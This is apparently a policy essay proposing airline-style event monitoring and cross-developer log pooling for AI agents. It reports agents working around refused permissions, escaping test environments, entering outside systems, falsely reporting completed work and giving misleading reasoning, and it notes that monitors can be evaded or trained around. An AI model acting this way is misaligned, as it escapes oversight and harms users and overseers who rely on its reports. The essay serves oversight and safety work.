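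Even when a log exists, software may check only a sample of it. According to the commentary, one of Anthropic's monitors covered 25% of consequential tool calls from common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. Random sampling at the lower rate would miss nearly all short incidents, because it has about a 2% chance of picking at least one exchange from a run of ten. For a run of 1,000, the chance is 86%.

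Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) argued that gaps in the company's monitoring probably had the same effect as a fixed drop in the detection rate, because its model was unlikely to seek them out. But danger can coincide with gaps that no model seeks out. The same document says the monitoring did not cover most evaluations, and the break-ins disclosed in July all happened during evaluations.

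### Five candidate events

The events below are illustrations, not an existing standard. The denominator is the number of chances the agent had to cause the event.

| Event | Trigger | Low, medium and high severity | Denominator | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working around a refused permission | The system refuses a request, and within 20 actions the agent tries to reach the same resource another way | The attempt fails; the agent reads the resource; the agent changes it | Refused requests | The user approved the other route after the refusal |
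| Irreversible action without confirmation | The agent deletes, sends, pays or publishes something without a recorded approval of that action | It affects the agent's own files; the user's; other people's | Irreversible actions | The user gave blanket approval at the start |
| Access outside the assigned task | The agent opens a system, account or folder that is not in the task's written scope | It only opens it; it reads private data; it changes data or uses passwords it finds | Tasks with a written scope | The scope left out a shared folder that the task needed |
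| False report of completed work | The agent reports a step as done, but the tool record shows that it failed or never ran | A minor step; the main task; a safety check | Completion reports that software can check | A sub-agent did the work, and its log is stored elsewhere |
| User reverses the agent's action | The user undoes a change within seven days | Part of the change; all of it; all of it, using a backup | Changes that the developer can follow for seven days | The user changed their mind |

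Suppose an agent tries to open a payroll folder, the system refuses, and the agent then finds and reads a copy in a backup folder. This is a medium-severity workaround. If the user had responded to the refusal by telling the agent to use the backup, the tool calls would look the same but the event would be false. An analyst can tell the two cases apart by reading the user's messages.

Some actions that developers have already reported fit these definitions fairly well. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases on real websites, all with minimal impact. Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and it used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web tool. Both resemble working around a refused permission. Claude also submitted a sensitive form when it should not have,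 which would count as an irreversible action if nobody could withdraw the form. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, which was probably outside its assigned task.

Some rates are available for similar categories. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, gives these results from the company's monitoring:

- **Getting around restrictions:** under 0.01% of completions, which are single responses from the model.
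- **Giving sub-agents extra permissions:** under 0.01%.
- **Clearly dishonest behavior:** under 0.0002%, or fewer than two per million.
- **Unauthorized data transfer:** under 0.0002%.

These rates are per completion, not per opportunity. Suppose an agent produces a million completions, meets 10,000 refusals and works around 100 of them. That is 0.01% of completions but 1% of refusals. If the next version requests fewer things it can't have, it might meet only 5,000 refusals, also in a million completions, and still work around 100. The rate per completion would not change, although the new version would be twice as likely to work around a refusal.

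The rate of dishonest behavior depends heavily on what counts as clearly dishonest. Anthropic lists overclaiming research results among the common mistakes its staff knew to expect from Mythos Preview. Such overclaiming can be common even when a monitor finds fewer than two dishonest completions per million, if most overclaims are honest errors or too subtle for the monitor to detect. Comparing the agent's report with the tool record catches both kinds of false report without anyone having to decide what the model intended.

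Severity levels need as much care as triggers, because they determine which events a person sees. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by accident. The monitor flagged both cases, but a second software stage did not pass them on to reviewers, probably because it focused on more dangerous kinds of misbehavior. Under the definition in the table, deleting other people's jobs without approval would have high severity, so both cases would have reached a reviewer.

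A user's reversal is the weakest evidence of an error, because people also undo good work. Reversals also miss errors that nobody notices. But a reversal is the closest of the five to an outcome, and software can find it without reading the conversation. A developer could track the share of changes that users keep, which would be a routine operational measurement. If that share fell after an update, analysts could look for the cause before anyone reported serious damage.

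### Anthropic's searches of its own records

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment. Two days later, Anthropic began looking for similar cases in its own records. It used an AI agent to speed up the search, which covered 141,006 runs of cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day, it had found three incidents.

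The search missed a batch of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. Scanning the batch revealed a fourth incident, from January. The search seems to have missed it because the list of records to search was incomplete, not because the incident was examined and not recognized.

Anthropic reported that September that it had then run a much wider search, covering about 481 million transcripts. These included everything from the team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, as well as training exercises, sub-agents' logs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic first picked out the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude then reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others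 of similar or greater severity.

No team of people could have done the second stage by hand. At five minutes per transcript, it would have taken about 770,000 hours.

The transcripts came mostly from tests and training, not from customers, so they are weak evidence of how often customers' agents do such things. They also don't provide a meaningful rate. The first search found one incident per 47,000 runs, and the wider one found one per 120 million transcripts. The second rate was about 2,500 times lower because the wider search included many records in which this kind of incident was very unlikely, not because Claude had become that much safer. Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter that Anthropic had not fully explained which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered. Without those details, nobody outside the company can tell what number of runs the three incidents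 should be divided by.

The wider search found all four known incidents. This is encouraging, but it is a weak test, because a search that detects only 75% of such incidents would still find all four about a third of the time. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the search.

A stronger test is to plant known cases among ordinary records and count how many the search finds. Anthropic tried this on a small scale with the second stage of its internal monitoring. It added five transcripts from a staff exercise to a day's traffic, and the software found four. With only five cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%, so a developer would need to plant many more.

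The searches led to changes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The company has since introduced software that blocks an attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It has also extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents.

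### Who can supply the missing account

When a recording doesn't show why an event happened, airlines ask the crew. An AI developer can ask several groups of people, each with different knowledge.

Users know what they wanted and often what happened afterwards. They already tell Anthropic about strange behavior through a thumbs-down button, emails and posts on social media. A thumbs-down is quick to give but may mean only that the answer was too long. If a user reverses a change, the developer could immediately ask one question, such as whether the agent misunderstood the request, did more than the user wanted or made a mistake.

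Operators, the companies that build a model into their own products, know which permissions they intended to give it. If an agent opens a customer database, only the operator may be able to say whether that was part of the job. Engineers know how they set up the agent and what they changed before an event. When the unlogged agent deleted jobs, the sub-agents skipped permission checks because old instructions were still in place. An engineer could have explained and corrected this.

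An engineer who has left an agent with too many permissions is in much the same position as a captain who has misheard an altitude. Reporting the mistake could help everyone, but the engineer might lose a bonus or a job for it. A developer could borrow from ASAP by promising not to punish honest mistakes, excluding deliberate sabotage, and having someone other than the engineer's manager review the reports.

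Reports from people also help check the software. OpenAI monitored tens of millions of coding sessions by its internal agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate testing, and none triggered the most serious kind. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, plus others they had not, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand.

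That is more reassuring if there were many reports. If employees had reported ten cases, a monitor that missed a quarter of all problems would have caught all ten about 6% of the time. If they had reported 50, it would almost never have caught them all. Employees are also more likely to notice and report blatant problems, which are the easiest for software to find.

### The model's own explanation

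A model's written reasoning is the most obvious substitute for a pilot's report, since it is already in the log. In July, Anthropic concluded that the models believed the systems they reached were part of a simulation, because the models had written this in their reasoning.

In September Anthropic admitted that it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements when judging what they believed. Its researchers had shown separate copies of one model, Claude Mythos 5, each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in only 1% of its actions.

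The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might be causing real harm. It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time, or 27% when they described its answer as a private note. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, answered 75% of the time that it was authorized to access a real company's system. When the researchers asked who had authorized it, it always conceded that it had no authorization.

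These explanations can also mislead monitoring software. Anthropic tested new monitors on the three July incidents and found that they would have missed the one involving Mythos 5 because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A trigger should therefore depend on what the agent did. If the agent opens a system outside the written scope, that should count as an event regardless of the reason it gives, which an analyst can consider afterwards.

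Developers, unlike airlines, can replay the same moment many times with one detail changed. The researchers inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope just before the point where Mythos 5 had taken a harmful action, and it stopped 90% of the time. When they put the reminder three turns earlier, it stopped only 40% of the time, and without a reminder it never stopped. This suggests repeating the scope before each risky action as a remedy, which the developer could then test in ordinary use. The replays have limits, because another model simulated some of the responses and each replay began partway through a run that had already gone wrong.

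### Setting limits without a flight manual

An airline can take many of its limits from the aircraft's flight manual. Nobody certifies how many files an AI agent may open or how far it may search for a solution, so a developer has to choose the limits itself and may choose ones that make its product look good.

Airlines make some of these choices too, when they base events on their own procedures or on an accident they want to prevent. A developer can base events on the permissions and scope it gives an agent, if they are written down. In the evaluations that led to the break-ins, no prompt stated which systems were in scope, so an event for access outside the assigned task could not have worked. There was nothing to compare the agent's actions with.

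Anthropic has since asked outside testers to specify the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt. It also wants them to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model that it has no access. That is sensible, because an instruction still applies if the model turns out to have access, as it did in these evaluations.

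Such limits still measure compliance more than danger. An agent can breach its scope by opening a harmless public page, or cause serious damage with permissions it properly holds. The event for irreversible actions covers some of that damage because it does not require the agent to break an access rule.

### Judgments where aircraft have sensors

A sensor measures how fast an aircraft is descending, but a classifier has to judge whether an action was reckless or a statement dishonest. Two classifiers may disagree, and one classifier may catch a behavior in a short record but miss it in a longer one. In one of Anthropic's tests, a monitor detected 87% of difficult cases on their own, 63% when harmless text came only before them, and 32% when long stretches of harmless text surrounded them. Anthropic considers the surrounded version less like its real monitoring, which checks each transcript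 many times.

People make mistakes when they review warnings. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed some valid warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. A second person should recheck a random sample of the dismissed cases, as with the alerts that FAA reviewers rejected around Washington.

The best reply to this objection is to use classifiers as little as possible for triggers. Software can search structured records for refused requests, deletions without approval and reversed changes. A classifier can then help judge severity and rule out false alarms, as analysts do with flight data. Developers should also have people read a random sample of the records the software did not flag, to estimate what it misses.

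A harder problem is that an AI model might alter its behavior to avoid setting off an event, which an aircraft can't do. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring, and the monitor caught almost none of the attacks that used the best strategy. When asked to guess the known weaknesses, Mythos Preview did not name them, but a more capable model might do better.

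Training could make event counts less reliable. If a developer penalizes a model whenever the monitor flags it, the model may learn to avoid the flag instead of the behavior. A pilot might similarly "manage the disc" by flying to avoid recorded events instead of focusing on the flight itself. Anthropic says it modified the classifier it uses in training environments so that it wouldn't encourage models to evade flags. Counts are more trustworthy if the developer never rewards a model for keeping them low.

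### New versions and broken baselines

An airline may fly the same type of aircraft for decades, but an AI developer may replace its model within months. A change in an event rate could then come from the new model, from users giving it harder tasks or from a new monitor. Changing the monitor might have a large effect. Early in Mythos Preview's internal use at Anthropic, one monitor flagged 0.3% of traffic, and it flagged 1% after the company let it reason before reaching a verdict. On a trend chart, that increase would look as if the agents were misbehaving about three times as often.

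Developers can deal with much of this by recording the model and monitor versions with every event. When the monitor changes, they can run the old and new ones on the same records for a while, or apply the new one to stored logs. To compare models, they can give each one the same tasks. Anthropic reported that in a simulated version of the July evaluations, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

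But controlled tests can't fully replace a baseline from real use. The newer models took harmful actions in the simulation only after stating that it was a simulation, so they might behave differently with real systems. A developer could also give the new model to a random share of consenting users and keep the rest on the old one. If the two groups have similar tasks and the same monitor, a difference in event rates is probably due to the model.

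### Private conversations

AI logs can contain medical records, legal problems and company secrets, whereas flight recordings contain little about a pilot's private life. Some business customers therefore pay for services that keep none of their data. Without stored data, it is harder to detect a harmful campaign split into many innocent-looking requests. According to the commentary on its August report, Anthropic is moving toward keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly to help detect such campaigns.

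In November 2026 the company also opened a public beta of an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which looks for misuse across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). Customers investigate the alerts themselves (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*). The system detects misuse by people, but a developer could use the same arrangement to look for mistakes by agents. The developer would then have to persuade customers to report what they learned, or it would know that an event had happened but not why.

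Aggregate analysis can find some problems without anyone reading a conversation. Software would process each log where it is stored and pass on only a few fixed fields, such as event type, severity, tool and model version. Analysts would see totals, and the system would hide any total based on fewer than, say, 20 customers.

Suppose agents work around 400 of 40,000 refusals (1%), but 120 of 3,000 (4%) for one file-storage tool. An analyst could test that tool and discover that its refusal message lists other places where the agent might find the file. The developer could rewrite the message and check whether the rate fell, all without seeing what any customer had stored.

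This works well for common problems but badly for rare ones. If only two customers use a tool, the system will hide their events, even severe ones. If software writes its own labels instead of choosing from a fixed list, the labels could also reveal a company's project or a person's illness.

The most serious events therefore need a different procedure, and the airline gatekeeper is a reasonable model for it. A small team, separate from sales and product staff, could ask the customer for permission to open one conversation for a limited time. The system would record who read it and delete the team's copy afterwards. If the customer refused, the developer would have to investigate by recreating the task with invented data.

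## Pooling AI deployment logs across developers

If a tool's refusal message leads one developer's agents to look for a way around it, other developers' agents may well do the same. Airlines pool their data to find shared problems like this. AI developers could too, but their logs are harder to share than flight recordings, and some failures affect only one company's model.

### When pooling would help

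As with airlines, pooling helps explain a rare failure only if it occurs at more than one member. Suppose five developers each have logs of a million agent tasks, and a failure occurs about twice per million tasks in any model that has it. The pool should contain about ten cases if all five developers' models have the failure, but still only about two if one does, and the pooled rate would then be a fifth of that model's rate.

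Keeping a separate count for each developer avoids this dilution. With enough cases, it can also help locate the cause. If all five developers were equally prone to a failure, two cases would both come from the same developer 20% of the time, but five cases would all come from the same developer only about 0.2% of the time. Five cases at one developer and none elsewhere would therefore point to that developer's model or setup.

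Real developers differ in size. A developer with 80% of the pooled tasks would have only a quarter more cases after joining, while one with 5% would have 20 times as many. The largest developers may therefore see little reason to take part, although they would contribute the most cases.

Suppliers are one likely source of shared failures. Anthropic reported that all four break-ins it found in its records happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner. Other developers using that partner's tests could have had the same problem. Attacks can also work on several companies' models. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) points out that researchers who discover a flaw sometimes tell one developer and overlook the others it affects. Similar training methods might also produce similar faults, but this is harder to establish. Anthropic searched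 its own training for the origin of Claude Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

Incidents that look alike can have different causes. OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed test environment and used stolen passwords and previously unknown software flaws to take test answers from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models reached the internet because someone had left a connection open by mistake. Checking the network settings would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but not necessarily OpenAI's. A pool that recorded only "model entered an outside system" would put both companies' incidents in the same category.

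Developers can also check for a shared failure without pooling any logs, by turning one company's incident into a test for other companies' models. Anthropic has built a test inspired by parts of OpenAI's incident. If several models fail the test, developers have good reason to combine records to find out how often the failure happens in real use. But developers can build these tests only for failures that somebody has noticed.

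### What developers share now

The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group formed in July 2026 after OpenAI's disclosure, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) on August 4. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting. The alliance had over 120 members by then, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were not among them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

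SAFE's members would report cases in which an AI system enters someone else's system without authorization, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it shouldn't. They would also report certain near misses. They would have to preserve the prompts, the agent's recorded steps, its tool calls, and the identities, permissions and passwords involved. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* gives most of the draft's deadlines, and Cybersecurity Dive adds the one for customers:

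| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies affected organizations |
| 72 hours | Notifies customers of a credible data exposure |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE a confidential initial report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Provides an update on the remedy |

Under the draft, the duty to report applies even if the model believed it was in a simulation. This is a good rule because the models' own explanations were unreliable in Anthropic's incidents. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments.

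An Nvidia executive compared the software that runs an agent to a flight recorder that experts could examine after an accident. But unlike flight data monitoring, SAFE would collect reports of incidents and near misses, not routine logs. Its records might show that agents had entered outside systems 40 times, but not whether that was in a million tasks or a billion. SAFE could find recurring causes, a goal set out in the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), but it couldn't measure how common they are.

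The Frontier Model Forum has the members that SAFE lacks. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information under an agreement the Forum's members signed in March 2025. The agreement covers flaws in models and their safeguards, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorized access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The companies have exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards), according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier developers.

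The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says the exchange has led to concrete improvements but gives no figures. The agreement mainly covers attacks and dangerous capabilities, not agents' everyday mistakes. But the Forum argues that voluntary channels are generally better than formal incident reporting for studying near misses and precursors, so its members have already accepted part of the case for pooling logs.

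Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, the independent evaluator that tested Anthropic's monitoring, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They also gave it confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and a public one about all four. The companies could not block the public report, but they could redact their own confidential information or leave the project without anyone being told. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although a benchmark would require such comparisons.

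METR later got deeper access at Anthropic. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an agreement for METR to investigate the four break-ins, initially for eight weeks. METR could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees could share confidential information with it. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access".

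Investigators do not always get what they need. METR wants to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a reader complained that outside investigators at OpenAI had no access to the model responsible for 95% of the activity. Another replied that OpenAI had twice let the investigators come back for more information.

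In *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, Higgins, an aviation professor, makes a proposal closer to airline practice. He suggests that an organization modeled on CAST could collect and analyze data generated by AI systems, along with reports from users. He does not specify which data the companies would hand over or who would hold it.

### How a pool of routine logs could work

Developers would face the same decisions as the airlines did when they set up ASIAS:

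| Decision | What ASIAS does | Whether it suits AI logs |
|---|---|---|
| What members share | De-identified flight recordings and crew reports | No, because a conversation can identify someone even without names |
| Who holds the data | MITRE, which is separate from the regulator | Yes, if the holder is also independent of the developers |
| Who approves a study | A joint government and industry board until 2024, joint working groups since | Mostly, but customers and outside researchers should take part |
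| What uses are forbidden | Commercial, competitive, punitive and legal uses | Yes, with an extra limit on training models |
| Who learns of a finding | Members and the industry's safety teams | Partly, because toolmakers outside the pool may need to act |
| What the public sees | Selected findings | Not well, because companies could block unflattering results |

Developers could share raw logs, event records or counts of events. Raw logs would let analysts look for anything, but they contain customers' private conversations and the developer's secrets. Event records with a few fixed fields would reveal less, although an unusual combination of values might still identify a customer. Counts would reveal even less, but analysts couldn't use them to answer questions that nobody had thought of beforehand.

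Agreed queries are a good compromise. The holder sends each developer the same program, the developer runs it on its own logs, and only the result leaves the company. The holder could ask how often agents work around refusals from one file-storage tool, then ask whether the rate depends on the wording of the refusal. This works only if developers keep their logs in compatible formats and run the program honestly. It makes sense to start with counts, add queries later, and ask for event records only when a particular problem needs them.

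**Who should hold the results**

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) examines incident reporting in nine industries. It finds that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because people report less if they expect a penalty. Its model for voluntary reporting is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because NASA does not regulate airlines.

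Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, complains in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that SAFE has no comparable public body. Governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers". The Frontier Model Forum has a working legal framework, but its members are the companies whose results it would hold. METR is more independent, though it acknowledges that needing good relationships with companies affected some of its decisions. A non-profit that held the results and had long-term funding no developer could cut off would be better placed to publish bad news.

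The holder would also need strict internal rules. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

No single developer should be able to veto a study. A developer could decline a query, but the holder should publish how many declined. If companies can leave silently, as they could in METR's pilot, readers can't tell whether the results omit the company with the worst problem.

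The Forum's agreement allows members to use shared information only for listed safety purposes, which include creating training data to fix known safety gaps. A log pool would need a tighter rule that keeps its detection software out of training, so that models don't learn to evade it. Developers could still train models to fix the underlying problem.

An AI pool should also notify non-members who can fix a problem, such as the maker of a faulty tool. Otherwise they could remain uninformed, as the helicopter operators around Washington were. Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would send reports of flaws to everyone affected. The center could also pass on the pool's findings.

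Deciding case by case what to publish gives companies too much influence. METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. The following month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that there were redactions.

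Accascina suggests keeping reports confidential but making the lessons public by default, with narrow exceptions that someone outside the company can review. A pool could go further by requiring members to agree on exactly which figures the holder will publish before they submit any data.

### A small first project

The following project is an illustration. Five developers would measure three events in their coding agents for a year:

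- working around a refused permission, per refused request
- taking an irreversible action without confirmation, per irreversible action
- falsely reporting completed work, per completion report that software can check

Software can find all three mainly by using structured records. Limiting the project to coding agents would make the companies' figures easier to compare, because an agent that books travel meets different obstacles from one that edits code.

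The holder would first check that the companies' software detects the same things. It could give each developer the same invented transcripts, with 200 known events hidden among ordinary work. Suppose one developer's software finds 180 of them and another's finds 120. In real use, the first developer reports 90 events per 10,000 opportunities and the second reports 60. After correcting for detection rates of 90% and 60%, both have about 100 events per 10,000 opportunities. Without the test, the developer with the weaker software would look safer. The ordinary transcripts would also show how many false alarms each company's software produces.

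Each quarter, the developers would count events inside their own systems and send the holder the totals, broken down by tool and model version. The holder would publish a norm for each event, without naming companies or giving the size of their traffic. The median would be a better norm than the average. If the five rates were 8, 9, 10, 12 and 31 per 1,000, the median would be 10, but the average would be 14, which would make four of the five developers look better than normal. The developer at 31 would know it had a problem, and the holder could privately suggest where to look.

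The project should expand only if it finds something that the companies had missed. The partners could agree in advance on a test for this. For example, at least three developers would need to have an event rate with one tool that is at least double their overall rate for two quarters in a row, and none of them could have already identified the problem. Requiring a second quarter would help rule out chance. The toolmaker or developers would then try a fix. If the rate fell at two or more developers, and it had not already been falling, the case for adding agreed queries and more kinds of event would be strong.

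If all the high rates came from one developer's model, there would be little reason to collect more detailed records. The norm might still be worth keeping because it takes few resources and lets developers see when their own results are unusual.

### Objections

**Companies will not give competitors useful information.** Anthropic said it redacted information "that could accelerate other AI developers" from METR's November assessment. Event counts are much less useful to a competitor than research results, but the number of opportunities for an event could reveal how much customers use a product, so only the holder should see that number.

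Competition law is a separate concern, because rivals would be exchanging information and agreeing on definitions. The Forum says its legal framework protects intellectual property and complies with antitrust law, so a pool could build on that framework. Each developer should still make its own decisions about how to change its products. Developers' commercial interest in appearing safe may be a harder obstacle. Higgins says that CAST decided early on that airlines would not compete on safety, and AI developers would need a similar understanding before they submitted figures that might embarrass them.

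**Users did not agree to have their conversations studied.** If each company counts events in its own logs, it doesn't have to send conversations to anyone new. But developers still have to process the logs, so they should explain this use to customers and respect contracts that forbid it. Leaving out customers who don't allow their data to be stored could make the rates unrepresentative, especially if those customers give agents the most sensitive work. The holder should therefore publish the share of traffic that the counts cover.

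AI users rarely have an organization like a pilots' union to negotiate for them, and an engineer who set an agent's permissions badly may have to rely on the employer's goodwill. Large business customers have some bargaining power because they can refuse to let a developer use their data. The pool could require its members not to punish engineers for honest mistakes, and let engineers complain directly to the holder of the pooled logs. This would be weaker than a union contract, because the holder might never hear about a broken promise.

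No outsider has a view of AI agents comparable to the radar view air traffic controllers have of aircraft. Justin Flores, a reader of Accascina's article, points out that controllers can see what aircraft are doing without waiting for a report, while an AI exchange would depend on what companies volunteer. Radar around Washington showed many more close encounters than pilots reported.

Random audits would be a partial substitute. Suppose a developer reports workarounds on 1% of refusals when the true rate is 2%. An auditor who checks 1,000 random refusals would expect about 10 workarounds if the rate is 1% and about 20 if it is 2%. If the auditor investigates whenever there are 16 or more, they would catch this developer about 84% of the time and wrongly suspect an honest one about 5% of the time. But audits can't catch events the developer never logged.

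Auditors may be easier to introduce than they were a year ago. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord on September 29, 2026. Anthropic says the companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Outsiders can sometimes see an agent's actions too. Flores notes that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by OpenAI's models five days before OpenAI disclosed it. Websites and toolmakers could report suspicious activity to the holder, which could compare those reports with the developers' figures. But some victims notice nothing, as Anthropic's July incidents showed.

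**Governments may be unwilling to offer leniency.** SAFE has no formal safe harbor, which would legally protect companies that disclose an incident. Flores thinks lawmakers would find it hard to offer AI companies the limited immunity that pilots get, especially after the summer's break-ins. The first project could probably do without a safe harbor, because it would share counts, which include little detail about any particular incident. Detailed event records would be riskier to share, since a lawyer or regulator could use them to build a case.

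A later agreement could, as in aviation, protect information about honest mistakes but not about deliberate or reckless conduct. Governments would have more reason to agree if the first project had already led to remedies.

The pool would not replace mandatory incident reporting, which China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted for general-purpose AI by November 2025. These laws set a minimum, which may be low. Legal researchers at LawAI think it is unclear whether existing US state laws cover one recent incident involving an AI agent.
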